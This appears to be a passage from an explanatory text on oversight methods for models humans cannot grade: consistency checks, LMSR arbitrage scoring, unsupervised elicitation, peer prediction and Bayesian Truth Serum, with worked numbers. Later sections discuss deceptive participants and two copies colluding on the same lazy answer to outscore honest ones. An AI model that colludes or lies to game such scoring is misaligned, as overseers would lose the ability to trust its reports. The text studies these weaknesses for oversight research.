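*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed such checks for models whose answers people can no longer grade, starting with chess. Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human, rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). When there are no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the board should not change the rating. Yet across 200,000 such positions, it changed Leela's rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In those 180, a beginner could tell that Leela had made a serious mistake. Letting the engine search eight times as far reduced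 the failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

They also tested forecasts by GPT-4, then a leading model. In one experiment they tried to fix a single kind of contradiction by telling GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question and answer the two together. The table shows how often it failed badly, before and after:

| Check | Original prompt | Prompt aimed at negation |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation add up to 1 | 10.9% | 2.9% |
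| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The two increases are only about five questions each, so they may be due to chance. But there is no sign that fixing one kind of contradiction fixed the others.

### What a contradiction is worth

A model that gives 0.50 to a claim and 0.60 to its negation is out by 0.10. So is one that gives 0.89 and 0.01, but its mistake is more serious, because probabilities near 0 and 1 make much stronger statements. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, allow for this by treating the model's probabilities as opening prices in LMSR markets and calculating how much an arbitrageur could be sure of winning. For a claim priced at *p* and its negation at *q*, the guaranteed profit is:

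−2b ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

At *b* = 100, an arbitrageur can make a profit of 4.1 from prices of 0.60 and 0.60 by selling about 40.5 contracts on each side. The sales bring both prices down to 0.50 and earn 44.6, and the arbitrageur pays out 40.5 on the side that wins. Prices of 0.50 and 0.60 allow a profit of 1.0, which Paleka and colleagues use as their threshold for failing a check. Prices of 0.89 and 0.01 allow a profit of 5.7.

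By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check on 58% of questions taken from forecasting sites. That is a poor result, but does it mean the forecasts were inaccurate? Paleka and colleagues compared a range of forecasters on questions with known outcomes. A positive number in the table means that the more consistent forecasters also had better Brier scores:

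| Measure | Forecasting-site questions | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording doesn't change the answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Taken together, the ten checks did only slightly better than an ordinary exam at picking out good forecasters, although the conditional checks look impressive on their own. Part of the correlation between consistency and accuracy exists because better models do better at both. The correlation is also across forecasters, so an operator can't use it to decide which of a good model's answers to distrust.

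A model can pass the weaker checks without forecasting well. If it answers 0.50 to every question, it passes seven of the ten checks. It fails the conditional ones because it gives "A and B" a probability of 0.50, when its other answers imply 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. On the news questions, the three checks it fails are the three that tracked accuracy best.

Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that asks a model related questions and replaces its answers with the prices that would remain after the arbitrageur traded. It became more consistent on the checks they used to correct it, but did not reliably improve in accuracy or on other checks. This makes sense in the pictures example, where the correction turns 0.60 and 0.60 into 0.50 and 0.50, which removes the contradiction but favors neither answer.

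### Training on the answers that fit together

A more ambitious idea is to search for the most coherent set of answers and train the model on it. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did this with pretrained models that had received no later training. Their method labels each of many statements true or false, and scores the whole set of labels:

Score = α × (sum of ln P(label | its statement and all the other labels)) − number of contradictions

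The first part is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, and α sets how much weight that part gets. The search starts with eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks a statement, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the others, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, to avoid getting stuck.

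One of their examples has four statements. The first says that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the second says the reverse. The third says that hacking a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the fourth says the reverse. Labelling the second and fourth true is consistent, but so is labelling the first and third true, so logic alone can't decide between the two pairs. The method picks the second and fourth because the model already has a fairly good idea of what "harmless" means.

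Wen and colleagues found that training on coherent labels worked almost as well as training on correct ones. Accuracy was 77.0% with coherent labels and 78.1% with correct labels on grade-school maths, and 90.9% and 92.0% on TruthfulQA. The most relevant task for oversight was guessing whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, which people got right only 60% of the time. The model trained on coherent labels reached about 80%, the same as with correct labels, so the method drew out knowledge its human supervisors didn't have.

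The method did no better than guessing when the right answer depended on a preference the model had no reason to think of. The test used an invented reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun.

Later work has made the success look less special. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that methods that took much less compute came close to the original results on the same data. On two of the datasets, training on the model's first guesses with the contradictions removed was almost enough. They also had trouble reproducing the original method, and in one attempt the labels reached about 75% accuracy and then fell to about 46%.

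They also found a leak in the TruthfulQA test. For some questions, the model could tell from the consistency rule that the proposed answers were either all true or all false. If one answer was obviously wrong, the model could infer that the others were wrong too.

Why should coherence help at all? Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that the supervision comes from pretraining. A coherent set of answers is one that the pretrained model finds jointly probable, so choosing it works when the model's picture of the world is close to the truth. They show that debate between two copies, each rewriting its case in response to the other's, is a version of the same search. (Their version has no judge.)

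Their own example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. Another 35% put mustard on burgers but disagree about what to put on fries. The most coherent pair of answers is mayonnaise on both, although more people put mustard on burgers.

### A coherent mistake

A model that misreads the third child's count as 18 can answer dozens of questions about the pictures and pass every consistency check, even though every answer that depends on that count is wrong. It will say that the first two children drew 13, that the third drew five more than both of them together, and that 5 + 8 + 18 = 31. It might put the chance that 31 is right at 0.95 and the chance that it is wrong at 0.05.

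Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested whether methods of this kind find the truth when something else in the data is more noticeable. In one test, they took pairs of maths solutions, one right and one wrong, and added a character who agreed with one of the two at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. In another, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, and nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than the facts. Labels that sort statements by party are coherent, but they don't answer the question in the prompt.

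The methods' confidence was also about as high on matters of political opinion as on maths. Canavan and colleagues used Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and they tested a relative of Wen's method that needs less compute, not the method itself. Truth might be more salient in larger models. But an operator couldn't easily tell whether a method had picked out truth or the wrong feature, because nothing in its output would show the mistake.

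### What a market adds, and what it shares

An arbitrageur earns nothing from the model that misread 18, because its prices add up to 1. But if the price of "ruled wrong" is 0.05 and a trader who has read the count correctly expects the judge to rule that way with probability 0.80, that trader can make an expected profit of 191 by moving the price to 0.80 at *b* = 100. So a market can correct a coherent mistake, as long as someone who hasn't made it has the 156 needed for the trade and a judge eventually rules.

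Markets also remove contradictions, since any trader can collect the arbitrageur's profit of 4.1. In the logical inductor described earlier, prices are fully consistent once they settle. But an operator doesn't have to pay traders to do all of this work. A single LMSR that covers both outcomes always quotes prices that add up to 1, and a program can check for free whether related contracts contradict each other.

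Contracts can also pay out on judges' verdicts. If one judge decides whether 31 is wrong and another decides whether it is right, both might say yes. Prices of 0.60 for each contract could then be accurate forecasts, and a trader who sold both for a total of 1.20 could have to pay out 2.

### Paying a model for predicting its peers

The operator can also compare answers from different models. In peer prediction, a participant earns more when its answer helps to predict what other participants say, and nobody needs to know the truth. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted a scheme with three roles. The source gives the answer that the operator wants to score. The target is another participant. The expert, which can be a much weaker model, estimates the probability of the target's answer before and after seeing the source's. The source's score is:

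ln P(target's answer | source's answer) − ln P(target's answer)

Suppose two models check whether 31 is wrong. Before they start, right and wrong are equally likely, and each check independently gives the correct result 70% of the time. Two honest reports then agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The expert starts at 0.50 for each report the target might give, and moves to 0.58 for the one that matches the source's. Agreement therefore earns ln(0.58/0.50), or 0.148, and disagreement earns ln(0.42/0.50), or −0.174. Multiplied by 100, the source's average scores are:

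| Source | Target | Source's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 1.3 |
| Always says "wrong" | Honest | −1.3 |
| Reports the opposite of what it found | Honest | −3.9 |
| Always says "wrong" | Always says "wrong" | 14.8 |

As long as the target is honest, the source does best by being honest too. The scheme's weak point is in the last row, where two models that skip the work and give the same answer score more than ten times as high as two honest ones, if the expert keeps expecting honest reports. An expert that had learned their habit would predict "wrong" with certainty beforehand, and the score would be zero. By the theorem behind the scheme, honesty is an equilibrium and no equilibrium gives a higher score, but the theorem assumes that all participants and experts start from the same beliefs and that the experts report accurate probabilities.

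### A tiny expert

Qiu and colleagues first trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. To repair it, they had four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, answer questions from 85 subjects. The expert was SmolLM, a model with only 135 million parameters and no special training. For each question, they paired a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one, then trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs using DPO (the preference training described earlier).

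This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert was about a sixtieth of the size of the model it was correcting. It also worked better than asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly. However, three of the four participants were honest.

They then measured how well the scores distinguished honest participants from deceptive ones. Direct judging was worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size, while peer prediction still worked even at ratios above 100. Peer prediction also became more resistant to deception as the size gap widened. Qiu and colleagues' explanation is that a weak juror depends more on each witness than a capable juror, who can work out most of the answer alone. An honest witness therefore helps the weak juror a lot, and a lying one does obvious damage to the juror's next prediction.

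A different test in the same paper is less flattering. It measured the correlation between each method's scores and whether the answers were correct:

| Size of expert or judge (billions of parameters) | Peer prediction | Consistency | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 7 | −0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

Correlations with a right-or-wrong label tend to be low, so the comparison between methods matters more than the size of the correlations. With the largest expert, peer prediction favoured wrong answers. Simply asking the largest judge gave the best single result. An operator would have to choose the expert by trying several on questions with known answers, as Qiu and colleagues recommend.

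The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy.

Lying can also score better than honesty when enough other participants lie. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, the scores favoured deception once two of the four were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, the scores still favoured honesty when two were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. The theorems cover only the case where a single participant lies.

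### Surprisingly common answers

In Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, each participant gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted.

Suppose ten models judge the total of 31. Seven miss the slip, say "right", and predict that 90% will say the same. The other three say "wrong", but they know the slip is easy to miss, so they predict that 70% will say "right". On average, the models expect 16% to say "wrong", but 30% do. Prelec's formula uses a geometric average of the predictions, which is 13.9%, so "wrong" scores ln(0.30/0.139) = 0.77, while "right" scores −0.18. "Wrong" wins because only the three models that chose it understood why others would disagree.

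*Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* (Liu, 2026) tested this with four language models on 871 code review items. Every version of the rule was about one percentage point less accurate than a plain majority vote, a statistically significant gap (p-values between 0.0039 and 0.031). The same pattern appeared on 150 questions from three standard tests. However, the rule gave better confidence estimates, with calibration errors 21% to 32% lower than under majority voting.

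This is compatible with the result with the tiny expert, because Liu used the rule to pick an answer from models not trained on it, whereas Qiu and colleagues used their scores as a training reward. Liu also had only four voters, which is very few for a method that looks for surprises in the distribution of answers. But Liu blames more basic problems. The models don't answer strategically, so the rule can't influence them through incentives. A model's stated confidence may not be a coherent belief, and the models learned from much of the same text.

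### What shared training data does to agreement

All these rewards treat agreement as evidence of truth, which is reasonable if the truth is the only thing the participants have in common. But models that learned from the same web pages also share misconceptions, so they can agree on a false answer.

In the peer prediction example, independent checkers earned 1.3 on average. If the participants are instead two copies that always give the same report, and the expert knows this, the source's report raises the target's probability from 0.50 to 1, which earns 69 every time. The copies earn the same amount even when both misread the third count. A participant who reads it correctly and disagrees with them loses points, but could make money in a market settled by a judge.

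As with Kohli's judges, choosing models from different families may not help much. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found that pairs of models agreed on errors more often than chance, by 10.3 percentage points when their pretraining had a common origin and by 11.6 points when it didn't. Adjusting the rule that combined the models' answers to allow for shared errors didn't make it more accurate either.

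### How many participants each method needs

| Method | Smallest number of models | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency check | 1 | Questions with a known logical relation |
| Training on coherent answers | 1 | Many unlabelled examples (Wen and colleagues used over 2,000 per task) |
| Peer prediction | 2, plus an expert | Mostly honest participants |
| Bayesian Truth Serum | 3 | Predictions of the others' answers |

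Prelec's formula for small groups requires at least three respondents, because it leaves the two it is comparing out of the totals. His other formula assumes an unlimited population and includes each respondent's own answer in the totals. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses that second formula as a training reward with 64 respondents, so each answer makes up 1.6% of the total it is compared with. With four respondents, it would make up 25%.

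These are the numbers needed to calculate a score, and a guarantee of honesty takes far more. When participants start from different beliefs, Qiu and colleagues prove that lying gains almost nothing if the numbers of participants and of experts are both at least:

(16K/ε) × ln(K/ε + a/δ)

Here ε is the largest tolerable gain from lying, *a* is the number of possible answers, and δ is the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. K is the sum of how much one answer can reveal about another and how far the participants' beliefs can differ, both measured on a logarithmic scale.

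In the example of the two checkers, the first part of K is 0.17. If beliefs can differ by up to a factor of two, the second part is 0.69. With two possible answers, ε = 0.05 (about the difference between honesty and lying in the example) and δ = 0.05, the formula requires roughly 1,100 participants and 1,100 experts. The bound is probably loose, since the experiments produced useful results with four participants and one expert. But it assumes that everyone's beliefs are drawn independently from a common population, and a thousand copies of one model would not meet that condition.
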